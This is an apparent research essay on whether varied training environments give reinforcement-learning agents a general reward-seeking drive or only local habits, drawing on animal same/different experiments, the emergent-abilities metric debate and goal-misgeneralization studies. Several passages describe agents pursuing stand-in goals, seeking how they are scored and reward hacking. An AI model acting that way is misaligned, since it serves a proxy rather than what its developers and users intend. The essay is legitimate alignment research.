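Psychologists were studying whether animals learn rules or memorise cases long before transformers existed. In one common experiment, an animal sees two pictures and a white rectangle, and earns food by touching the lower picture if the pictures match or the rectangle if they differ. Eight pictures make only 64 possible pairs, so an animal could memorise them all. Researchers then double the set repeatedly and test the animal on pictures it has never seen. *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* (Wright, Kelly and Katz, 2021) describes such experiments with two primate and three bird species, using sets of 8 to 1,024 pictures.

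By the usual standard, an animal has fully learned the concept when it does as well on new pictures as on familiar ones. The table gives results for this task and for matching, in which the animal must choose the one of two pictures that matches a sample.

| Animal | Task | Size of training set | Result with new pictures or symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | Same/different | 8 to 128 | Equal to familiar pictures at 128 |
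| Clark's nutcrackers | Same/different | 8 to 1,024 | Equal at 128 |
| Pigeons | Same/different | 8 to 1,024 | Equal at 256 |
| Pigeons | Matching | 3 to 768 | 50% (chance) at 3, over 80% and equal by 768 |
| Archerfish | Same/different | 6, then 60 | 53% (chance) after 6; failed to learn with 60 |

The nutcrackers have the best-described curve. According to *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), their average accuracy on new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the set size, so each doubling added about the same amount. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* reports that magpies, also corvids, improved with set size too and reached full concept learning at 128 pictures. Both curves are gradual, but averaging over several birds could hide sudden changes in individual birds.

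Longer training does not explain the gains. Some pigeons trained on only the original eight pictures for as long as the others, took tests at the same points, and never transferred. A rhesus monkey treated the same way improved on its second and third tests, then fell back to chance on the fourth. This resembles how the general solution fades in some transformers, though one monkey is weak evidence.

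The birds don't seem to have memorised pairs either. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues started separate groups on 32, 64 and 1,024 pictures. A set of 1,024 pictures makes over a million pairs, about 16,000 times as many as a set of eight, yet the birds that started with it learned only somewhat more slowly. Birds that started with 32 pictures also transferred better than birds that had worked their way up to 32 from eight. The effect of a dose therefore depended on what came before it, which is one more reason to train a separate agent for each dose.

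The matching experiment in the table comes from *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons* (Daniel, Cook and Katz, 2015). As the pigeons' set of pictures doubled eight times, their accuracy on new pictures rose from chance to match their accuracy on familiar ones. But pigeons can also change abruptly on this task. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes an experiment in which pigeons trained with two stimuli did not transfer, while pigeons trained with three transferred very well. Two stimuli allow four layouts of sample and choices, which a bird can easily memorise, and three allow twelve.

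This result depended on making the birds peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared. In an earlier experiment, pigeons that pecked once or not at all failed to transfer. Colombo and Scarf suggest that the pecking leads a bird to compare the sample with the choices instead of seeing all three stimuli as one pattern. Daniel and colleagues' pigeons also began with three pictures but did not transfer at that stage, so other details of the procedure must matter too. Pigeons' transfer on the same kind of task can therefore improve suddenly or gradually, depending on the procedure.

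Fish have so far not been shown to learn a general same/different rule. Newport, Wallis and Siebeck (2015), in *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)*, trained archerfish to choose between a pair of identical symbols and a pair of different ones by spitting water at them. Of five fish trained with six symbols, one passed, but it then scored at chance with new symbols. This fish got 25 more sessions with 60 symbols and never learned the larger task. All five fish easily learned to pick one shape out of four, so they could see the symbols and were willing to work. The set may still have been too small, or the procedure may have been wrong for fish, as it had been in early studies of pigeons.

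### When resemblance passes for a concept

An animal can do well on new stimuli because they look like old ones. Suppose a pigeon learns to choose a circle when the sample is a circle, and then succeeds with ovals. It may have learned to match, or it may be treating ovals as circles. Colombo and Scarf therefore argue that test stimuli should be completely unlike the training stimuli, for example colours after training on shapes.

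Experimenters can misjudge which stimuli look different to a learner. In one experiment, pigeons learned to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. But pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green, so the birds could have succeeded by responding as they had in training. Zentall, one of the experimenters, accepts in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (2021) that this may have played a role. He finds a later experiment, which trained pigeons on shapes and tested them on colours, more convincing. Colombo and Scarf are still doubtful, because pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway. A fast start on a test is informative only when compared with the performance of learners without the earlier training.

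As with sets of environments, the problem grows with the dose. In the same/different experiments, people rated how similar the training and test pictures were, and their ratings had little or no correlation with the animals' accuracy. This counts against the objection, but only if animals judge similarity roughly as people do, and the colour experiment shows that pigeons sometimes don't.

In *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012) taught chickadees to tell sequences of identical sounds from sequences of different ones. The birds could do this with new notes inside the pitch range they had trained on, but only to a limited extent outside it. If the researchers had tested only within that range, the birds would have appeared to have the full concept rather than a bounded one.

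An animal may also have a concept but fail to show it when the test uses new stimuli. Zentall points out that pigeons tend to fear new things, and that this alone often lowers their accuracy at first. He and his colleagues avoided this problem by using only familiar colours in unfamiliar combinations. Some pigeons had learned to choose the colour that differed from the sample. Their accuracy barely fell when the experimenters replaced the correct colour with another that also differed, but it fell sharply when they replaced the matching colour, which the birds were supposed to avoid. The birds had apparently been finding the match and choosing the other colour. Experimenters could test an agent similarly by rearranging tools and rules it already knows, so that an unfamiliar interface would be a less likely explanation for failure.

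### The rule can change while the motive stays the same

Daniel and colleagues kept their pigeons at 80–85% of their normal weight so that the birds would work for grain. Other experimenters also rewarded their animals with food, however many pictures they used. Similarly, the transformers trained to reduce the same kind of prediction error with 64 tasks as with a million. Greater variety changed how these learners solved their problems, but it need not have given them a new or broader motive. Some switched suddenly and others gradually, so neither pattern alone can establish that an agent has acquired a general drive, though a sudden switch might still be some evidence for one.

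A general rule may even reduce success. Daniel and colleagues took pigeons that had already learned to choose either the matching or the non-matching picture, and trained them in sessions where matching earned grain in the first half and non-matching in the second. With familiar pictures, the birds learned to switch during a session. With new pictures, they mostly went back to the rule they had learned first, in both halves, even though it was now wrong half the time. Only four birds reached this test, but they were plainly applying a general rule to new pictures, with little regard for which choice currently earned food.

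The animal result closest to a general way of finding out what counts as success comes from a much older experiment, described by Zentall. Monkeys had to learn, for one pair of objects after another, which object hid the reward. They could only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but after that they could choose correctly by keeping the same object if it had hidden the reward and switching if it hadn't. Their accuracy on the second trial rose from about 65% on early pairs to about 98% after some 60 pairs. The monkeys had learned a method that works for any pair of objects, and they had presumably wanted the reward from the start.

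## Would a jump or a gradual rise in transfer point to a unified drive?

The shape of the dose-response curve can't settle the question by itself, because either a jump or a gradual rise in transfer can occur whether agents have acquired a unified drive or just more habits. There are reasonable arguments for linking each shape to one hypothesis. Transfer that stays low and then jumps would suggest a unified drive, while transfer that rises smoothly, and only on tasks like those in training, would suggest more habits.

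### The argument from shape

If an agent learns only separate habits, its success should grow gradually as environments are added, and only on tasks that those habits fit. A unified drive would apply to every task, so extra environments should do little for structurally novel tasks until the agent acquires the drive, and then performance on all of them should improve at about the same dose. Meinke's critical diversity, above which reward-seeking takes over, would provide a mechanism for this jump. Small transformers can make a similar jump, though they acquire a skill rather than a drive.

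How strongly a curve supports one hypothesis depends on how likely the curve is under each of them:

odds of a drive after seeing the curve = odds before × P(curve | drive) / P(curve | habits)

Suppose a jump would appear in 50% of experiments where agents acquire a drive and in 2% of those where they acquire only habits. Someone who started with even odds between the two should be 96% confident of a drive after seeing a jump. If habits produced a jump in 30% of experiments, that confidence should be only 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a jump is strong evidence of a drive only if habits rarely produce one.

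### How habits alone can look like a jump

Suppose each training environment teaches a habit that solves a random 2% of the test tasks, independently of the other habits. After *k* environments, the agent can solve a share 1 − 0.98<sup>*k*</sup> of the tasks. The table also gives a harder case, in which every test task requires five different habits and each environment has a 2% chance of teaching each of them.

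| Environments | Tasks solved if one habit is enough | Tasks solved if five habits are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 8% | 0% |
| 16 | 28% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 73% | 20% |
| 256 | 99% | 97% |

When each dose is four times the last, results are usually plotted on a logarithmic axis, where the one-habit column forms a steep S-shaped curve. But the agent doesn't change suddenly. The first environment adds two percentage points, the 64th adds about half a point, and no environment adds more than the one before it. On a linear axis, the curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens.

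Changing the axis doesn't remove the jump in the five-habit column. There, each new environment adds more than the one before until about the 80th, because a habit is useless until the agent has the other four. A researcher who tested only 16, 64 and 256 environments would see 0.2%, 20% and 97%, and could easily conclude that a general ability had suddenly appeared above 16.

On the one-habit curve, transfer rises from 10% to 90% only when the number of environments increases about 22-fold. Changing the share that each habit covers moves the curve along the logarithmic axis without changing its steepness. A rise from 10% to 90% within a doubling of environments would therefore rule out simple coverage. But if every task requires five habits, a fourfold increase is enough, and the curve gets steeper as tasks require more habits.

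*Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) describes a threshold in transfer that coverage might explain. Its reinforcement learning agent chooses where to put five sensors on a clamped plate. The agent handled unseen environments after training on a representative 75% of the full set of environments, but did much worse after training on less. The researchers suggest that the training set had to be diverse enough. But the unseen environments were variants of the training ones, so a smaller training set may have left more of them without a close match in training.

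### How scoring can look like a jump

A test that gives credit only for a perfect result can also make steady improvement look sudden. If an agent must get ten steps right and has the same chance of success at each, raising that chance evenly through 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises full success from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. Partial credit in the sorting environment of Zeng and colleagues follows the same arithmetic, so a list with 80% of its numbers in place earns 0.11 and one with 95% in place earns 0.60.

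Researchers have already debated whether language models gain abilities in jumps as they grow. Several groups had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and large ones have, and which seemed to appear abruptly at unpredictable sizes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric causes most of these jumps. For example, if a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, it gets an *L*-digit answer entirely right with probability of roughly *p<sup>L</sup>*. When *L* is large, a smooth rise in *p* then looks like a jump in whole-answer accuracy.

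Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers scored whole answers, but the improvement was smooth when the researchers scored the same answers by how many pieces of text were wrong. The researchers also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one that requires an exact match and one that marks a multiple-choice answer as right or wrong. The researchers also produced sudden-looking abilities in image-processing networks by choosing suitable metrics.

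Besides the metric, they blame too few test questions and too few models at the large end of the scale. Both problems could affect experiments on environment diversity. If an agent's true success rate on ten-step tasks is 0.6%, a test of 50 tasks will record no successes about 74% of the time. Slow early progress then looks like no progress, and the first recorded success looks like the start of a new ability.

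Some researchers doubt that the metric explains the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability a model assigned to the right answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's predicted probabilities. All three began to improve markedly once the model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where sharp changes remain under continuous metrics.

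The survey also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. The statistic divides the overall gain by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the overall gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below the cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

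The choice of scoring method can't explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including the average length of the words a model produces and its vocabulary size.

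The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a claimed jump is more convincing if it persists when researchers change the metric, change the prompt and break the results down by type of task, and if they can find a mechanism for it inside the model. That seems a sensible standard here too, but meeting it would show only that the jump is real. The jump could still be in skill rather than in a unified drive.

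Measures of goal pursuit can have the same flaw. Suppose researchers label an agent in the greenhouse as looking for the standard of success if it opens at least three old records. If the average number of records opened rises gradually from one at the lowest dose to five at the highest, the label may still flip from "no" to "yes" within a single step of the dose. Researchers should therefore report how many records each agent opened, and when, as well as the label.

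### How a real drive can rise gradually

An agent may have the drive but lack the skill to act on it. Suppose every agent trained on eight or more environments has the drive, and so looks up how the greenhouse run is scored. Once it knows this, an agent trained on 16 environments grows a good crop 20% of the time, one trained on 64 does so 40% of the time, and one trained on 256 does so 60% of the time. Transfer rises steadily from 16 to 256 environments, although the drive was already fully present at eight.

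The drive may also be partial. The almost abrupt change in Meinke's model occurs only if training runs to completion, and agents with a limited training budget could stop while they seek reward in 10%, 30% or 60% of attempts. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained also shifted gradually at a fixed budget.

Finally, some runs may acquire the drive and others not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies of each model size, differing only in random seed. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that did badly. As the models grew, the most common result jumped, but average accuracy rose much more smoothly because the share of successful copies grew gradually.

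Researchers who trained one copy at each size could have drawn almost any conclusion, because the curve jumped with some seeds and was close to a straight line with others. This split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring did not cause it. The population as a whole did change abruptly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for the task. No copy with two layers succeeded, but some with three did.

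They also ran an experiment that resembles the puzzle about the agent with two explanations. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule follows the sentence's grammatical structure and is correct for English, while the other is a shortcut based on word order. They tested each model on sentences where the two rules give different results, to see which rule it had learned. The dose was the share of other training sentences whose structure hinted at the grammatical rule.

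When 10% of those sentences gave the hint, average accuracy on the test jumped from near zero to about 80%. But some of the 80 copies scored 0%, which means they had learned the shortcut, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the sentences gave the hint, some copies learned the shortcut. If a general drive behaves like the grammatical rule, more diversity might make the drive more likely without guaranteeing it.

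A smooth average is therefore quite likely whether or not the agents have a drive, so smoothness alone is weak evidence for habits. The original argument's other claim, that gains from habits stay local, holds up better.

### Reach is better evidence than steepness

Researchers can measure reach by plotting each agent's gain on a test task against the distance from that task to the nearest training environment. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) did this with small transformers trained on 20 regression problems, each defined by a list of five hidden numbers. A new problem's distance was the straight-line distance from its list to the closest training list. The transformers did worse on more distant problems, and distance predicted their performance well.

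In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) taught a language model 64 programming contest problems and tested it on four increasingly distant kinds of variant. They compared reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate reference solutions, and with putting a worked example in the prompt without changing the model's weights. To compare the methods at a similar level of learning, they used saved copies of the model that solved about the same share of the original problems. The table shows the change in success rate from the untrained model, in percentage points.

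| Test problem | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Matched example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original problem | +46 | +43 | +40 |
| The same problem in another programming language | +38 | +20 | +33 |
| The same task behind a new story | +14 | 0 | +35 |
| A different problem of the same type | +8 | −6 | −7 |
| An unrelated problem | +12 | −2 | −12 |

The three columns have similar values in the first row but differ considerably in how far the gains transfer. Gains from reinforcement learning shrink as the variants become more distant but remain positive. The worked example helps as much with a new story as with a new language, but stops helping once the problem itself changes. A single average over the four variants would hide these differences.

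Learning speed was also a poor predictor of how far the skill transferred. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues added hints during reinforcement learning, the model reached the same success on the original problems in 60 or 70 updates instead of 170, but did worse on the two most distant kinds of problem. Increasing the number of training problems from 64 to 256 did not change the general shape of the transfer profile, so more examples of one kind did not extend transfer. All of these tests are in contest programming, where the model writes a program and test cases decide whether it passes. The greenhouse is much further from training than even the unrelated problems.

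In an experiment on environment diversity, test tasks tend to be closer to a training environment as the dose rises, which allows a stronger test. Suppose an agent solves 40% of the tasks close to something it trained on and 5% of the distant ones. With four environments, 10% of test tasks are close, so it solves 8.5% overall. With 64 environments, 70% are close, so it solves 29.5%. Total transfer more than triples, although success at each distance stays the same. If the agent relies on habits, the curve of success against distance should be the same at every dose.

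If agents develop a unified drive, the curves should separate as they train on more environments, with success rising even on tasks still far from all of those environments, say from 5% to 25%. The gain may still shrink with distance, as transfer does in Meinke's simulations. A general pattern differs from a habit in how far it transfers, so this comparison works whether transfer jumps or rises gradually.

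Test environments can differ from the training data in more than one way. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a program to predict from records of an agent's work whether the agent would succeed, and scored how well it ranked successes above failures, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. On records from a language model it had never seen, the score rose from 0.795 to 0.835 when the training data came from two other models instead of one. On unseen sets of tasks, it did no better than an untrained version, however large the training pool. A plot with only one kind of distance could have shown either steady progress or none, depending on which kind it used. For agents, it would make sense to plot differences in rules, actions and sources of reward separately.

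One weakness of the test is that distant tasks may be harder. In the programming experiment, the unrelated problems had an average difficulty rating of 2,076, compared with 1,706 for the original problems. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore also report each gain as a share of the room for improvement, (*r*<sub>after</sub> − *r*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>before</sub>). For example, an increase from 22% to 34% is 12 points, or about 15% of the room for improvement. Another weakness is that with many training environments, few distant tasks may be left unless researchers hold out whole families of structurally novel tasks.

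A boundary where transfer stops also doesn't prove that the agent has only local habits. The agent may lack the skills it needs beyond that point, or its drive may cover one broad area such as coding, as the uneven spread of reward hacking between kinds of task suggests. Gains on distant tasks are strong evidence against purely local habits, but better general reasoning could produce them too.

### How many doses, repeats and tests

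To tell a threshold from a smooth curve, researchers need several doses inside the rise. The one-habit curve rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in environments, so fourfold steps put two or three doses inside the rise and doublings put four or five. The five-habit curve rises over only a fourfold increase, so fourfold steps would usually put one dose inside it, and researchers would need steps of about 1.4 times to get four. Meinke's simulations used 16 doses between 1 and 10,000 environments, each about 1.8 times the one before. Real training is too expensive to space doses that closely across the whole range.

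A two-stage plan would use less compute. Researchers could first train three agents at each of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 environments, which takes 15 runs. If most of the change fell between 16 and 64, they could add five doses in that range, such as 20, 24, 32, 40 and 48, with eight agents at each. The total of 55 runs would take roughly 19,000 to 83,000 chip-hours if each used as much compute as one of Zeng and colleagues' runs.

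Ecologists have argued about how to divide such a budget between more doses and more repeats. *To replicate, or not to replicate* (2018) reports simulations and two experiments in which many doses without repeats revealed curved responses better than fewer doses with repeats. *To replicate, or not to replicate* (2019), a reply with the same opening title, argues that the simulations relied on a faulty measure of success and that repeats still matter. *Connecting theory and data demands reevaluation of experimental design* also used simulations and found that designs differ greatly in how well they identify the true shape of a curve. For AI agents, the case for repeats near a suspected threshold is strong, because Zhao and colleagues and Nguyen and Reddy saw runs split into two groups there.

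The number of runs needed per setting depends on how rare the smaller group is. If half the runs acquire a drive, three runs will all agree 25% of the time, so the split won't show, but eight will all agree less than 1% of the time. If only a fifth acquire it, researchers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Showing that the runs form two distinct groups takes more runs. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, and got a clear answer with 80 runs per setting.

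For the shape of the curve itself, statisticians use threshold regression. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, a software package for this purpose, describe several models. In the two simplest, the outcome depends on the dose *x* as follows:

step: *y* = α + β · 1(*x* > *e*)

hinge: *y* = α + β · max(*x* − *e*, 0)

Here *e* is the threshold, and 1(*x* > *e*) equals 1 above it and 0 otherwise. The step model jumps at the threshold, while the hinge model stays flat up to it and then slopes. A more flexible model allows a jump and a slope on both sides. In an experiment on diversity, *x* could be the logarithm of the number of environments.

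The software tries many possible thresholds and keeps the one that fits best. A jump will seem to fit well somewhere even in random noise, so the software also simulates how good the best fit would be if there were no threshold. A fit counts as evidence of a threshold only if it beats nearly all of the simulated ones. Fong and colleagues still call it "especially challenging" to decide whether there is a jump at the threshold or only a change of slope.

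Their own simulations had at least 250 data points. With 250, the middle half of the estimated thresholds in the step model spanned 0.31 units, compared with a typical spread of 1.6 in *x*. In the model with slopes and a jump, it spanned 1.47, so the threshold could be almost anywhere near the middle of the data. Each simulated point was a single yes-or-no outcome, which is noisier than an agent's score on hundreds of test problems. So 55 runs give more information than 55 of those points, but may still be too few to locate a jump within a curve that is already rising.

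A significant result also wouldn't rule out a smooth curve. The test compares a threshold with a flat or straight line, and a steep S-shaped curve from overlapping habits would also fit better than a straight line. Researchers should therefore also fit the coverage curve, [1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>*m*</sup>, where *c* is the chance that one environment teaches a given habit, *k* is the number of environments, and *m* is the number of habits a task needs. They can then check whether the threshold or the coverage curve better predicts runs left out of the fitting. Repeating the test across several nested chains would show whether one particular environment causes the jump.

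The table combines the shape of the curve with its reach. It applies when researchers have ruled out scoring effects and the test tasks are structurally novel.

| Curve | Reach | If agents acquire a unified drive | If agents acquire only habits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Gains include distant tasks | Expected above a critical diversity | Unlikely, unless general skill also improved | Strong against habits alone, but supports a drive only if agents also look for what counts as success |
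| Jump | Gains stop at a boundary | Possible if the drive covers one kind of task or skills run out | Expected if tasks need several habits | Weak to moderate for habits |
| Gradual rise | Gains include distant tasks | Expected if the drive is partial or appears in some runs | Unlikely, unless general skill also improved | Nearly as strong against habits alone as a jump with the same reach |
| Gradual rise | Gains stop at a boundary | Possible if skills run out beyond it | Expected | Moderate for habits |
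| No rise | None | Possible if doses, training or skills are too small | Expected if no training environment resembles the test | Weak for habits |

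## Does more diversity change which goal an agent pursues?

More diversity can change an agent's goal, but only if the added environments include situations where the intended goal and the proxies the agent could learn instead call for different actions. Most of the evidence comes from small game-playing agents trained from scratch. These are far simpler than current language-model agents, but experimenters can put the goal and its likely proxy in different places and watch where the agent goes, which measures its goal separately from its skill.

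### A coin at the end of every level

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Running to the end had earned the same reward as touching the coin in all 100,000 levels, so training had given the agents no reason to prefer the coin.

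Next, the researchers trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. Placing it randomly in 2% of levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, made agents much less likely to run past it, and higher percentages helped further. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck as lacking skill, and separately counted those that missed the coin but reached the end as having the wrong goal.

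The experiments also needed a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A simple program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is little evidence that it had a partly correct goal. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

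Their company, Aligned AI, also tested a remedy. An agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and an algorithm proposed two reward functions that fitted its earlier training. A person chose between them, and after further training the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This is a company's test of its own proprietary method, but the person's single choice supplied information that 100,000 levels had not.

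Even a single agent in a single game may not have one goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to move right, but the part that estimates future reward had learned to value the wall, giving its highest values to positions just before it.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

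Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether an agent that scores badly is pursuing something else or is simply lost. For a recorded path τ, it compares two probabilities:

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here *R* ranges over possible goals, *d* ranges over fixed rules for turning observations into actions, and η gives the probability of each before seeing the path. If the reward is low but the first sum is larger, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tried this on program-generated paths on a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The sums quickly become impractical in larger environments, so experiments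 usually rely on simpler checks, such as scoring the agent on the stand-in goal.

An agent trained on too few levels tends to fail in new ones without pursuing any goal, so Langosco and colleagues list diverse training as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation. In a dose-response experiment, adding more levels of the same kind can turn a clumsy agent into one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

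### Widening the range of places

Another way to vary the dose is to spread the goal's possible locations over a larger area. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer worked reliably even in training.

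CoinRun agents needed much less variety of this kind. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents on about 100 million levels, drew the coin's position from a range that started at the right-hand end, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Agents trained with the coin always at the end scored nearly the same when it was invisible, so they were probably touching it by accident. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The two experiments differ in the game, the network and the number of levels, so they can't show why a small range was enough in only one of them.

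### How many levels must separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, in which an agent could pursue a proxy goal perfectly and still fall short on the intended goal. If the intended goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

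A few such levels may not be enough. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that perfectly pursues the stand-in loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at an agent that wholly pursues the stand-in. For example, when 1% of levels are distinguishing, a corner-seeking mouse can score within 0.01 of a perfect one. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible, so the researchers ran experiments to find out when it happens.

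The experiments used three games in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze. In each game, agents trained with 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, or with 0% or 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed before agents generalised as intended.

| Game | Intended goal | Stand-in goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
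| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well in the ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they used their skills to pursue the stand-in instead of the intended goal. They earned little of the real reward and scored highly on the stand-in, which the researchers measured but never trained on.

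These shares can amount to many levels. Each run in the first game lasted 200 million steps, and the training method drew new levels at every update. With 256 mazes running in parallel for 128 steps per update, each run used about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, roughly 16,000 of those levels had the cheese away from the corner, yet agents still misgeneralised. In CoinRun, about 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins had brought a great improvement. Neither the number nor the share of varied levels needed in one game seems to carry over to another.

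The amount needed also depends on how conspicuous the stand-in is. In the dish game, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one. When the researchers showed each in one layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels, and adding layers for the dish made it much less so. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match the better methods described below.

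Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried limiting how far from the corner the cheese could be in the distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, agents did badly whatever the limit, even when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. This result may differ from that of Shah and colleagues because every level in their experiment drew the coin's position from the wider range, whereas here the remaining levels still had the cheese in the corner. A wide range may do little if the agent rarely encounters it.

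### Making rare levels count for more

A training method can make better use of the same supply of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured an agent's regret in a level θ, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible:

*G*(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ).

Regret is the gap between the best expected score any policy could get and the expected score of the agent's policy. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. Regret-based training stores levels where the agent's regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. It therefore increases the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from its stand-in, without anyone having to identify the stand-in in advance. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best possible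 score on any mixture of levels in the same family.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods led agents to the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. The most flexible method also made new levels by slightly editing its stored ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, it was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

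In practice, the best possible score is usually unknown, so regret-based training has to estimate it from the highest score so far. With this estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. Chests are scarce in the game's distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high score there by chance, and the method underestimates the best possible score. The method also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless its edits could create them.

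These results are a problem for any dose-response curve that measures diversity only by the number of environments. Two agents can train on levels from the same generator for the same number of steps and still learn different goals, because one spends more of its training on levels where those goals call for different behavior.

### What decides which stand-in wins

When several goals fit an agent's training equally well, something else determines which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, although both choices were consistent with their training.

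Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices more systematically. They trained small image-processing networks in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes made twelve goals. The researchers then trained copies of each of the twelve agents on a second goal, giving 108 agents in the main analysis. They trained another 190 with a second, irrelevant object in some mazes. They tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

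The agents' preferences among new objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

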